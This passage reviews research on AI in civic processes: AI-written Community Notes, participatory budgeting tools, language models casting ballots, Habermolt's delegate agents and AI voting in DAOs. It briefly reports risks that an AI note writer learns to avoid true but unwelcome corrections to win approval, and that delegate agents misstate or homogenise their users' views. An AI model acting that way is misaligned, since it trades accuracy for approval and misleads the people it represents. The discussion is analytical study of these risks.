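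In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached public display | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
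| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI's notes got better ratings but reached the public less often, which Li and Bakker attribute mainly to timing. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. Comparing ratings only from people who rated every note removes much of this disadvantage, and the AI's notes scored slightly higher in that comparison. But the difference in how many notes qualified for display wasn't statistically significant in this smaller dataset.

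Li and Bakker report that the AI had an advantage across the political spectrum, but a very uneven one. In their model, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This gap matters because the system depends on agreement between the two sides. The AI was also better at writing an acceptable note than at recognising when people wanted one, and it tended to take posts too literally and correct jokes, satire or personal opinions.

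AI writers have since become much more important to Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's own team built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because it predicts which posts will get a successful note, and partly because it deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. Even so, it got a note displayed on only about one in ten of the posts it submitted notes for.

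The company's AI writer learns from past ratings which notes people accept, and uses this to draft, filter and delete notes. This is a sensible way to produce notes that both sides find helpful, but people endorsing a note doesn't prove that the system behind it is aligned with them. The system could also learn to avoid true but unwelcome corrections, because notes that one side rejects add nothing to its score. Human writers are scored by the same rule, but they can choose to ignore it.

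Miller and colleagues say that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86% since the system opened to them. They regard the AI's work as an addition to what people write, because 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. They think volunteers saw the AI's note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. Some volunteers may instead have missed the post, or given up because the AI usually proposed a note first. On posts where the company's AI and another writer both proposed notes, the AI was first 60% of the time. The increase in the total isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how many notes people would have written without the AI.

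People's willingness to rate notes also limits how far the system can grow. Of the notes still undecided in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings.

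## Proposing, sorting and choosing projects in participatory budgeting

Bowling Green's residents could back every popular idea because nobody had to pay for any of them. In participatory budgeting, people have to choose, because money spent on a playground can't also pay for a bus shelter. Before the vote, staff or volunteers cut residents' proposals down to a manageable list.

Cities have used AI mainly to help residents find and read proposals. Researchers have also tested language models that predict the winners or fill in ballots, but these studies reran past votes, so the AI's choices never affected a real budget.

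### Translation and duplicate proposals

The website for The People's Money, New York City's citywide participatory budget, has built-in automatic translation. It runs on Decidim, an open-source participation platform that Brazil's national government also uses. People Powered's guide for organisers, *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*, reports that translation is the most common AI feature on such platforms, available on 19 of the 30 it examined. Human translators are generally more accurate, but many programmes can't afford them.

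Machine translation probably matters most for residents' own proposals, which arrive in large numbers and in any language. A city can still pay a person to check the final ballot, where a wrong street name or price could lose a project votes.

The number of platforms with translation doesn't show how many people vote because of it. New York could learn more by comparing the languages people use on the site with those spoken in each neighbourhood. Translation also doesn't help people who are offline. In 2020, 8.1% of the city's households had no internet access and 12.8% had it only through a mobile network, according to slides from the NYC Civic Engagement Commission.

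Another problem is that duplicate proposals can split support, for example between two requests for the same cycle path. Decidim therefore shows a list of similar entries when someone publishes a proposal. DataForGoodBCN explains in *Intelligent recommendations*, a suggestion posted on Decidim's website, that the software finds these entries by comparing sequences of three characters. This method would probably fail to match "bike lane" with "cycle path", though they mean nearly the same thing. DataForGoodBCN recommended using word embeddings to compare meaning instead of spelling. The site lists the suggestion as accepted and in progress.

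Residents posted so many proposals on Decide Madrid, the city's participation website, that hardly any could succeed. They had posted over 26,000 and cast more than three million votes of support, but in several years only two proposals reached the 27,000 votes required for further action. The proposals were for city policy rather than budget projects, but residents have the same difficulty finding similar ideas in participatory budgeting.

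Cantador, Bellogín and colleagues used stored data from the site to test software that recommends proposals to individual residents (*Personalized recommendations in e-participation*). Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues instead grouped the proposals by subject (*Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, 2021). Their software identified 40 topics from the words people used, tagged each proposal by topic and listed the 50 others most similar to it. They tested these tools in a laboratory with 14 volunteers.

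The volunteers took an average of 381 seconds to find four similar proposals with the original tags, 225 with the new tags and 157 with the lists of similar proposals. They also rated the matches slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Automatic summaries of residents' comments were less successful, averaging 3.1 out of 5 for relevance.

The time savings are large enough to be convincing even with 14 people. But Arana-Catania and colleagues had also hoped the tools would help more proposals reach the threshold, which a laboratory test couldn't show. They suggested a trial on a real site in which only some users would get the new tools. A current language model would probably group the proposals better than their older technique, but the same trial would still be necessary.

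### Help with writing a proposal

Residents may know what their street needs without knowing how to turn it into a proposal. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) considers how AI could help them do this on Participe+, the platform that São Paulo launched in 2020, but it doesn't report a trial. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) gives a tool for creating projects together as an example of AI in participatory budgeting.

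A writing tool could help people who struggle with official language compete with those who write for a living. It could also make proposals more alike if it steers residents towards the kinds of project that usually win, and it would probably increase the number of proposals to read. A city could test this by offering the tool to a random half of the people who start a proposal, then comparing who finishes and how many proposals are feasible in each group.

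### Predicting which projects will be popular

Cutting down the list of ideas already takes a lot of work. The City of Cambridge (2026), in Massachusetts, received more than 1,100 ideas for its latest participatory budget and put 20 projects on the ballot. Between October 2025 and February 2026, nearly 80 volunteers developed the ideas into proposals and met city staff to assess their need, impact and feasibility.

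Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, tested whether software could do a first sort of projects by predicting the results of six past votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. First they gave two language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, the list of projects and asked them to pick the most popular ones. The models did little better than chance. Adding the previous winners to the prompt made the results worse, partly because the models made up more of their answers.

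A more careful method worked better:

1. For each project, the software found the most similar projects from the city's previous vote, including some from the same district.
2. It gave a language model those projects with their costs and vote counts, and asked how many votes the new project would get.
3. It ranked all the projects by these estimates.

The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Mistral scored between 0.39 and 0.56 with this method. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.56 means that the predicted ranking puts 78% of project pairs in the right order. Conventional machine-learning models usually scored lower. In Toulouse, the best of them scored 0.30, compared with Mistral's 0.39.

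That information is useful, but a city couldn't safely use it to discard many projects. Toulouse funded 72 of 183 projects in 2024. A shortlist taken from the top of the models' rankings would have needed between 140 and 164 projects to include all 72, depending on the model and prompt, so at best it would have removed less than a quarter of the list. Wrocław funded only five of 50 projects in 2017, and a shortlist would have needed between about five and 29 projects to include them all.

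Zambrano and colleagues also had to test the method on projects that people had already shortlisted, because the full lists of submissions weren't available. Nobody knows how well the method would work on Cambridge's 1,100 raw ideas.

Even a perfect prediction of votes would not fully show which projects belong on a ballot. Software trained on past votes could give a high score to a playground that the city already built last year, or a low score to an unfamiliar idea that residents would support once they had read about it. Residents might also learn to copy phrases from previous winners to get higher scores. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend using the ranking only as one input to human review. They argue that a documented method could still be more transparent than a volunteer committee with vague criteria. That seems right, as long as staff also review some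 low-ranked projects to see what the software is missing.

### Language models that fill in ballots

Other researchers have asked language models to vote. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) started from an online experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich, choosing among 24 projects that each cost 5,000 or 10,000 francs. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B and collected 180 ballots from each model for each voting method. In some runs, they added a profile based on one student's survey answers, such as their district and whether they cared most about nature, culture or transport.

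The main comparison used ballots on which each voter picked exactly five projects. Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one of them. Two ballots that share two projects score 2/8, or 0.25, while ballots filled in at random would average about 0.13.

| Agreement with the students | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
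| Overall ranking of projects (τ), no profile | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Overall ranking of projects (τ), with profile | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Individual ballots, no profile | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Individual ballots, with profile | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Even with a profile, GPT-4 typically matched only about two of a student's five choices. The overall ranking was more accurate because some individual errors cancelled out. Asking the models to reason about their preferences before voting made almost no difference.

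The errors also followed patterns. Without profiles, GPT-4 voted heavily for transport projects, especially cycling, perhaps because the prompt described the voter as a university student. Profiles reduced this bias but made GPT-4's ballots more self-interested than the students' own. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, while GPT-4 relied too much on these details.

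Reversing the order of the projects on the list changed the models' collective results, and for LLaMA-2 the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. Each ballot still came with a convincing explanation, so a resident who read the explanation for a single AI vote would be unlikely to notice that the vote partly depended on the order of the list.

In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked language models to choose projects from voters' age, sex and education instead of their votes. The test used 24 small budget votes by online workers, with about 75 voters each. The models sometimes chose better sets of projects without the votes than with them. This may be because they inferred people's preferences well or because they were bad at adding up votes. Zambrano and colleagues object that such a tool could let a city run a budget vote without asking anyone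 to vote, which residents might find hard to accept.

GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 are now old models, so their scores are little evidence of how well a current one would do. LLaMA-2 tended to give out more than the ten points allowed on one type of ballot, and newer models are much less likely to make mistakes like that. But even a better model can't infer that someone wants a bench outside the clinic if nothing in their profile suggests it.

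### How the method of equal shares works

The effect of AI votes also depends on how a city counts them. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes first and skip any that no longer fit the budget, which can let a majority decide how to spend all the money.

Suppose ten people vote on how to spend 100,000. Six approve A1 (30,000), A2 (30,000) and A3 (40,000), and the other four approve only C (40,000). Choosing by vote count spends the whole budget on the three A projects, so the four people who wanted C get nothing.

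The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and each person's share can only pay for projects that person supports. It considers projects in order of votes and, in this example, settles ties in favour of the cheaper project:

1. Each voter starts with 10,000.
2. The six supporters of A1 pay 5,000 each for it.
3. The same six people pay 5,000 each for A2, which leaves them with nothing for A3.
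4. The four supporters of C pay 10,000 each for it.

The method therefore funds A1, A2 and C. C's supporters are 40% of the voters and control 40% of the money, which is exactly what C costs. In general, if g of the n voters want projects that cost c in total, and the budget is b, their combined shares can pay for the projects if

(g / n) × b ≥ c

provided they haven't already spent the money on something else.

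The method spends the whole budget in this example, but it typically leaves some money unspent, as Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*. A city then needs another rule for spending the rest, such as funding the most popular unfunded project it can still afford.

Thach and colleagues used a language model to look for better rules for selecting projects. The model wrote rules as computer code, and software tested them and gave the model the more successful ones as examples for the next round. On more than 600 past votes from North America and Europe, the resulting rules generally satisfied voters more than existing proportional rules did and were about as fair by the researchers' measure. People still do the voting, and a city can publish the finished rule before anyone votes. But residents may find a rule written by a language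 model harder to understand than one that gives everybody an equal share.

### The Aarau replay

The Swiss town of Aarau used equal shares for its 2023 participatory budget, City Idea. Its 1,703 voters each divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) replayed this vote with AI in place of some of the voters. It used the 505 voters who had also completed a survey about their background, politics and preferred kinds of project. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, all old models now, received each person's survey answers and filled in a ballot as if they were that person.

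The AI ballots reproduced people's votes poorly. When a person had preferred one project to another, the AI ballot showed the same preference only 5.2% of the time on average, which may be no better than a random ballot. Agreement was higher in a hypothetical vote on five projects (27%) and in US elections with two options (82%).

The collective results matched much better. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the AI voters' results agreed with the human results 68.8% of the time on the same kind of measure, well above the figure for choosing projects by vote count. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes a match more likely. Its advantage shrank but remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

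Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules protect the outcome from AI errors. They say this is because cheap projects need very little support under equal shares and so tend to win no matter who votes. With 80% of Aarau's voters missing, the method still funded 84% of the original winners. But if project costs determine much of the result, a match with the human outcome is weak evidence that the AI understood anyone's preferences. Rerunning the vote with random ballots in place of the AI ones would show how much the models contributed.

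The researchers also tested whether AI could make up for low turnout. They removed voters whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills, then added AI ballots for some or all of them. On average, this restored about 1.7 winning projects that had dropped out and removed one that should not have won. The AI ballots recovered more of the original result for these voters than for voters removed at random, but the average difference was less than one project.

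These "abstainers" had all voted and completed a survey. A city would know far less about people who actually didn't vote, unless those people had agents that had interviewed them, as Habermolt's users do. Majumdar and colleagues would use AI only for people who intend to take part but face a barrier, and exclude those who abstain deliberately. To tell the two groups apart, a city would probably have to ask people, and it could then ask them about the projects too.

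### How AI votes can remove a project

In the example with ten voters, suppose four more people were eligible but did not vote. The city adds AI votes for them, all for the A projects. Fourteen voters now share the 100,000, so each voter's share falls to about 7,140.

A1 and A2 now have ten supporters each, who each pay 3,000 per project. Together they have about 11,400 left, which isn't enough for A3. C's four supporters have only about 28,600, so they can no longer pay for C. The city gives the unspent 40,000 to A3, which has ten votes to C's four.

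If the absentees really wanted C, the AI votes removed a project that they would have helped to fund:

| Who votes | Funded by vote count | Funded by equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| The ten people who took part | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2, C |
| The ten people and four AI votes for the A projects | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| All fourteen people, with the absentees voting for C | A1, A2, C | A1, A2, C |

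Under equal shares, leaving the absentees out would have produced the same result as counting their real votes, so adding the AI votes made the outcome worse. The Aarau replay suggests that equal shares may be more stable on average, but a project can still lose if its supporters can only just afford it, because every extra voter reduces their shares.

The AI could have been wrong about half the absentees and still produced the right result. If two of its four votes had gone to C, the project's six supporters would have had about 42,900 between them, enough to pay for it. But a model's errors often go in the same direction, as with GPT-4's votes for cycling projects, so adding more AI votes can strengthen a mistake instead of averaging it out.

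A city that wanted to try AI votes could count the ballots with and without them before announcing the winners. If a project's funding depended on the AI votes, staff could contact some of the absentees and ask what they wanted.

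## Letting AI agents speak for people who are absent

Aarau's AI voters worked from survey answers, and the people they represented never saw the ballots. An agent could represent its user better by interviewing them beforehand and accepting corrections afterwards. Habermolt, a website where agents deliberate for their users, does both, and Low and colleagues have published data on how well each part works.

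### From an interview to a group position

Habermolt hosts deliberations on political, social and ethical questions. The process has seven parts:

1. **Interview.** The user chats with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it considers worth keeping in a written memory. Users can also connect an agent that they run elsewhere.
2. **Joining.** The agent joins deliberations by itself, or its user sends it to a particular one, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.
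3. **Opinion.** The agent writes two to four sentences in the user's name. Its instructions tell it to start with a clear claim, never to hedge or present both sides, and to admit when the memory gives no clear answer.
4. **Statements.** The agent reads everyone's opinions and can propose a group statement if it thinks an important position is missing.
5. **Ranking.** Each agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.
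6. **Re-counting.** There are no rounds. When an agent adds a statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and counts again. Agents can move it up or down later.
7. **Review.** A weekly email shows the user one thing the agent recently did, with a link for editing, rewriting or withdrawing it. A language model chooses the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user.

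The model reviews each action against the agent's memory, so if the agent misunderstood its user in the interview, its mistaken opinions will match the memory and look safe. Because counting is continuous, the winning statement can change without any person acting, and there is no final result unless the creator closes the deliberation.

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each, which is probably far more than most users would have written themselves.

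### Agents that sound alike

If agents represent different people, their opinions should differ. Low and colleagues used software to score how similar in meaning the opinions within the same deliberation were, up to a maximum of 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
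| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial memories. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default position on a topic overrides the information it has about the user. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably run on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

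The comparison with topic interviews is weaker than it looks from the averages. It is based on only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview about a topic probably have stronger or more unusual views on it. Some of the similarity may also be real, since people who sign up for an experimental AI platform may agree about a lot. A better test would be to have users write their own opinions before seeing their agents' versions, then check whether the agents' opinions are more alike than the users'.

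If the agents are more alike than the users they speak for, those users will appear to agree more than they do. Fifty-four opinions may contain far fewer independent views if the model supplied most of the content.

### Statements that people accept and statements that officials can use

Low and colleagues describe a trade-off between representativeness and actionability. For example, a group could probably agree that AI companies should be transparent. Fewer members would agree that companies must publish a safety report within 30 days of releasing a model, but an official could more easily act on that statement.

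They measured it in their replay of ten deliberations, which compared ten methods of writing a group statement. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges. For representativeness, the judges decided whether each participant's agent would prefer a method's statement to one from a standard method, in which a language model reads all the opinions and writes a single statement. For actionability, the judges scored each statement from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (text that reads like legislation).

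| Method | Preferred to the standard statement (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One request for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Standard method | 50% / 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Both judges ranked Habermolt first for representativeness and the specific request first for actionability, but they differed on how much representativeness the specific request loses. In Claude's ratings, it loses only six percentage points, which many organisers would accept. In GPT's ratings, it loses 36 points and does much worse than the standard method. With only ten deliberations and no ratings from people, there is no good way to tell which judge is closer to the truth.

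The judges also worked from the agents' memories and opinions. If an agent wrote something generic on its user's behalf, a generic group statement would look like a good match, even if the user wanted something more specific. The scores therefore measure, at best, how well a statement represents the agents.

Low and colleagues had worried that agents would write statements to win the vote instead of expressing what their users believed. More surprisingly, methods that separated writing from ranking scored worse on representativeness than Habermolt's procedure. To make the results more specific, Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement. The agents would then need to rank the new text too. Otherwise, the group could end up with commitments that nobody had accepted.

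### Why few users correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, ignored the emails, or not known that their agents had joined anything. The revision rate is consistent with all three explanations.

Low and colleagues could partly separate them by recording who opens the review page and leaves the opinion unchanged. They would learn more by showing a random sample of users a randomly chosen opinion and asking whether those users would sign it. That would give an error rate, which the site doesn't have.

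There is some evidence about what agents get wrong. In 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion. Most wanted one of three changes:

- **A weaker claim.** One user changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure.
- **A missing position.** Some users held a second view alongside the one the agent had given.
- **Simpler language.** One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

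About half of these exchanges followed an email that deliberately picked out risky opinions, so they can't show how common such errors are. But one might expect overstatement and missing positions from an agent told never to hedge or present both sides. Low and colleagues wrote those instructions to avoid bland, balanced summaries, but may have caused a different kind of misrepresentation.

Correcting an agent usually updates its memory, which affects its future opinions but not those it has already submitted elsewhere. The user has to find and fix each of those, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. The site also can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind.

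### Judging an agent by the outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing an agent by its effect on the group's decision, rather than by asking users whether they would sign the opinions it writes. By this standard, a good representative leads the group to an outcome equivalent to the one the group would have reached if the absent person had taken part.

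They argue that matching a person's words is too strict a test, because much of what people write makes no difference to the decision. It is also too lenient, because a small difference in wording can grow as other participants and the decision procedure respond to it. They therefore measure the gap

D = max L( E[Q(ω) with the people], E[Q(ω) with the agents] )

Here ω is the final outcome, Q(ω) is how much each participant values it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. L measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum covers every decision procedure and every way of valuing outcomes that the researchers want to consider. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

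Suppose five neighbours vote on closing their street to cars at weekends, and an AI agent votes for one of them. She wants the closure because a van nearly hit her son, but the agent wrongly writes that she wants peace and quiet. It still votes for closure, so it passes a test that checks only whether the result of the vote is the same. If the other four neighbours all favour closure, the agent would pass even if it voted against.

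Now suppose the other four split two to two on closing the street until 6 pm. The agent reports her reasons correctly but wrongly gives 5 pm as the time she wants cars back, so it votes against. The agent fails because this error of only an hour reverses the result.

The test is useful because it focuses on errors that matter to the group. But an agent that passes under one procedure may fail under another. The invented reason made no difference to a vote, but it could change a statement written by the Habermas Machine, which takes people's reasons as input. People may also object to a false quotation regardless of the outcome, especially on a public website.

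A single person rarely changes the outcome in a large group, so almost any agent would pass a test that replaces one person at a time. A thousand agents could each pass and still produce the wrong result together if they all made the same mistake. Since Habermolt's agents tend to sound alike, researchers should also test replacing everyone with agents at once.

Jarrett and colleagues ran a replay study with data from 2,290 participants in Habermas Machine experiments. They trained language models on some people's critiques of draft statements, then had the models write critiques on behalf of other people, based on their written opinions. The mediator revised each draft using either the real critiques or the artificial ones.

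Participants' predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all when trained agents replaced one person or the whole group. In a separate comparison of the statements themselves, replacing one person's critique with an agent's changed the statement little, even when the agent had no special training. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. If so, an agent for someone with an unusual objection could seem like an adequate substitute even if it left the objection out.

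In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances of the issue, while the larger one kept the warning.

Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for trying out a decision procedure before people use it, and the results support that use. They don't advocate letting agents replace people in real decisions. The agents wrote only the critiques, and a model estimated how much participants would agree with the outcomes, so nobody knows whether the real participants would have found them equivalent.

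### Predicting people's policy choices in Brazil

An agent that votes on many proposals needs to predict choices its user has never discussed. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested such predictions in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices, each between two of 67 policy proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

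The researchers further trained six existing language models on the choices of half the volunteers. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from traits such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models usually predicted people's choices better than a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict. This is reasonable evidence that the models had learned something beyond party loyalty.

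An agent that is right 77% of the time gets nearly one choice in four wrong. It would also give the same answers for any two people with the same recorded traits, so it represents a type of person more than an individual. The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. With real choices from only 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, the researchers could explain roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding AI predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. The improvement was much smaller when they started with real choices from more people.

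Estimates improved further when the model could also learn from some of a person's own choices. That supports Habermolt's decision to interview users, though an agent might learn more from a few direct choices between policies than from a casual chat.

All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people more accurately than others. If agents like these voted for everyone, conservatives and less educated people would have the same number of votes but less control over them. Some answers also depended on which policy came first in the prompt. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models aren't ready to run such a voting system. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may well be more accurate, but higher average accuracy wouldn't show whether the gap between groups had closed.

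### Simulated citizens and the Shin-Kori reactors

Predicting which of two policies someone will choose is easier than predicting how their mind will change in a discussion. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the participants before they received any information, after they had studied the issue, and after a three-day session.

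Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models. For each model, they created 498 agents, each based on one real person's answers to the first survey and given that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who took a side.

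| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, whereas the real participants favoured resuming it. Each model correctly named the real outcome when the researchers asked about it directly, so the simulations could have reproduced that outcome from the models' existing knowledge, but they didn't.

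The debates seem to have mattered little. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, the final percentages were within nine points of those from the debates. Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. When agents believed the argument was their own, 81–93% changed sides. When they believed it came from another participant, only 10–57% did, depending on the model.

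Many of the real participants made up their minds during the process, which their steady percentages don't show. More than a third were undecided at first, and only 3% were at the end. An agent that speaks for an undecided person has to guess what that person would have decided, and the simulations give little reason to trust such guesses.

This wasn't a fair test of agents like Habermolt's, which know far more about their users than five facts. The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. Most of the models are recent, but the researchers turned off their reasoning modes. Still, the study is a warning about agents that know little about their users. In a related test with 640 invented Korean citizens, two agents of the same sex and similar age, education and region gave identical first and second choices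 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people. Agents representing real users may also give overly similar answers if they know little about them.

### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

AI agents already cast votes that can move real money in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO manages shared software and funds through votes among people who hold its digital tokens. Members usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, and software can carry out the result automatically. Members can delegate their votes to someone else. Turnout is often below 10%, which makes it attractive to have agents vote for absent members.

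The largest dataset comes from *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), which gave one AI voter 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and reports that its choices aligned strongly with the actual votes. But the agent received data on how the voting had gone, along with the mood of the forum discussion and movements in the token's price. A simple rule of backing whichever option was ahead might have matched the votes just as closely. The agent was also told to promote the organisation's long-term growth, so the result doesn't show whether an agent can represent a particular member.

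Cybergov, a system on the Polkadot blockchain, casts real votes but doesn't represent individuals either. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, its developer, Karim, proposed a council of three language models with different goals: strategic growth, the near-term health of the network, and security. The system votes for or against a proposal only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. It began voting in 2025 with tokens delegated by the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot.

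In *Cybergov V0*, a technical account of the system, Karim argues that three models should judge better than one. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the three will be right about 65% of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes, which would reduce this advantage. The system's better feature is the digital fingerprint it publishes of each vote's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can use it to detect tampering and check how the system reached a vote, though not whether the vote was wise.

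The closest experiment to Habermolt with money at stake took place in Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. According to L2BEAT, an organisation that votes in the DAO, the DAO agreed in September 2024 to lend the voting power of 7 million of its tokens to a project called Event Horizon for a year. The project would share this power among small token holders to give them a reason to vote.

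Event Horizon reports that only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. It then offered agents that users could set up in under two minutes by answering questions, and within two weeks it had about 150 voters. An agent read proposals and forum discussions and kept voting until its user told it otherwise. Users could preview a vote and step in. By Event Horizon's figures, each voter controlled about 43,000 tokens' worth of votes, the same voting power as someone holding about $21,500 in tokens at the time, when 1,000 tokens cost roughly $500.

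The increase shows that convenience matters, but the number of active agents doesn't measure how many people are paying attention. Event Horizon asks whether 10 human voters are better than 10,000 agents that match their users' wishes with 90% accuracy, but it never measured its own agents' accuracy. It also had trouble with fake accounts, which are especially dangerous when each new account brings voting power, so it tightened its checks and offered to abstain whenever its votes might decide a close contest. Abstaining would have protected the DAO, but it would also have prevented the agents from deciding anything controversial.

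In May 2025, L2BEAT pointed out that the DAO had never approved the switch to AI and proposed a vote on it. In the forum discussion, *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate complained that nobody had set clear measures of success at the start. Another asked who controlled the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December. The DAO cut the project's voting power to 100,000 tokens and took back the other 6.9 million.

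Event Horizon supported the cut, and its own pool of voters backed it by 189 votes to 25, with three votes for removing all of Event Horizon's power and one abstention. Users may have thought the agents had too much influence, or the agents may have been influenced by the forum, which they also read and where most delegates were calling for the cut. Event Horizon did not publish how many users had checked their agents' votes.

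## Whether participants accept the result and officials act on it

People can switch off their AI agent if they dislike how it votes, but people who take part in a public decision have to live with the result, even if they wanted a different one. Political scientists call it losers' consent when those who didn't get their way still accept the decision as fair. Even the winners may stop taking part if officials don't act on the result.

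### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested whether AI could increase losers' consent. Their 181 participants were US residents with work experience, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

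The researchers had built two tools. One was an AI interviewer, which spoke with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on these issues. The other was a display of what the interviewees had said:

1. A language model read each transcript and predicted the person's support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. It was right about people's positions 82% of the time on average.
2. The software placed everyone on a map according to their predicted support and how relevant their experiences were.
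3. The viewer opened three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support. Each included a short biography, extracts from the interview and recordings of the person's own voice.
4. The viewer could browse other profiles before seeing the decision.

Forty-two participants did the interview and saw the display, 48 did only the interview, 44 saw only the display and 47 did neither. Every decision was designed to go against the participant's own view, because people scrutinise fairness most closely when they lose. The table shows the effect of the display in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

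| What participants reported | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Learning about the topics | 0.93 |
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 |
| Trusting the decision | 0.71 |
| Being willing to abide by it | 0.34 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 |

The first three effects are large, and the last two just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The display seems to have made losing more acceptable, but people's support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

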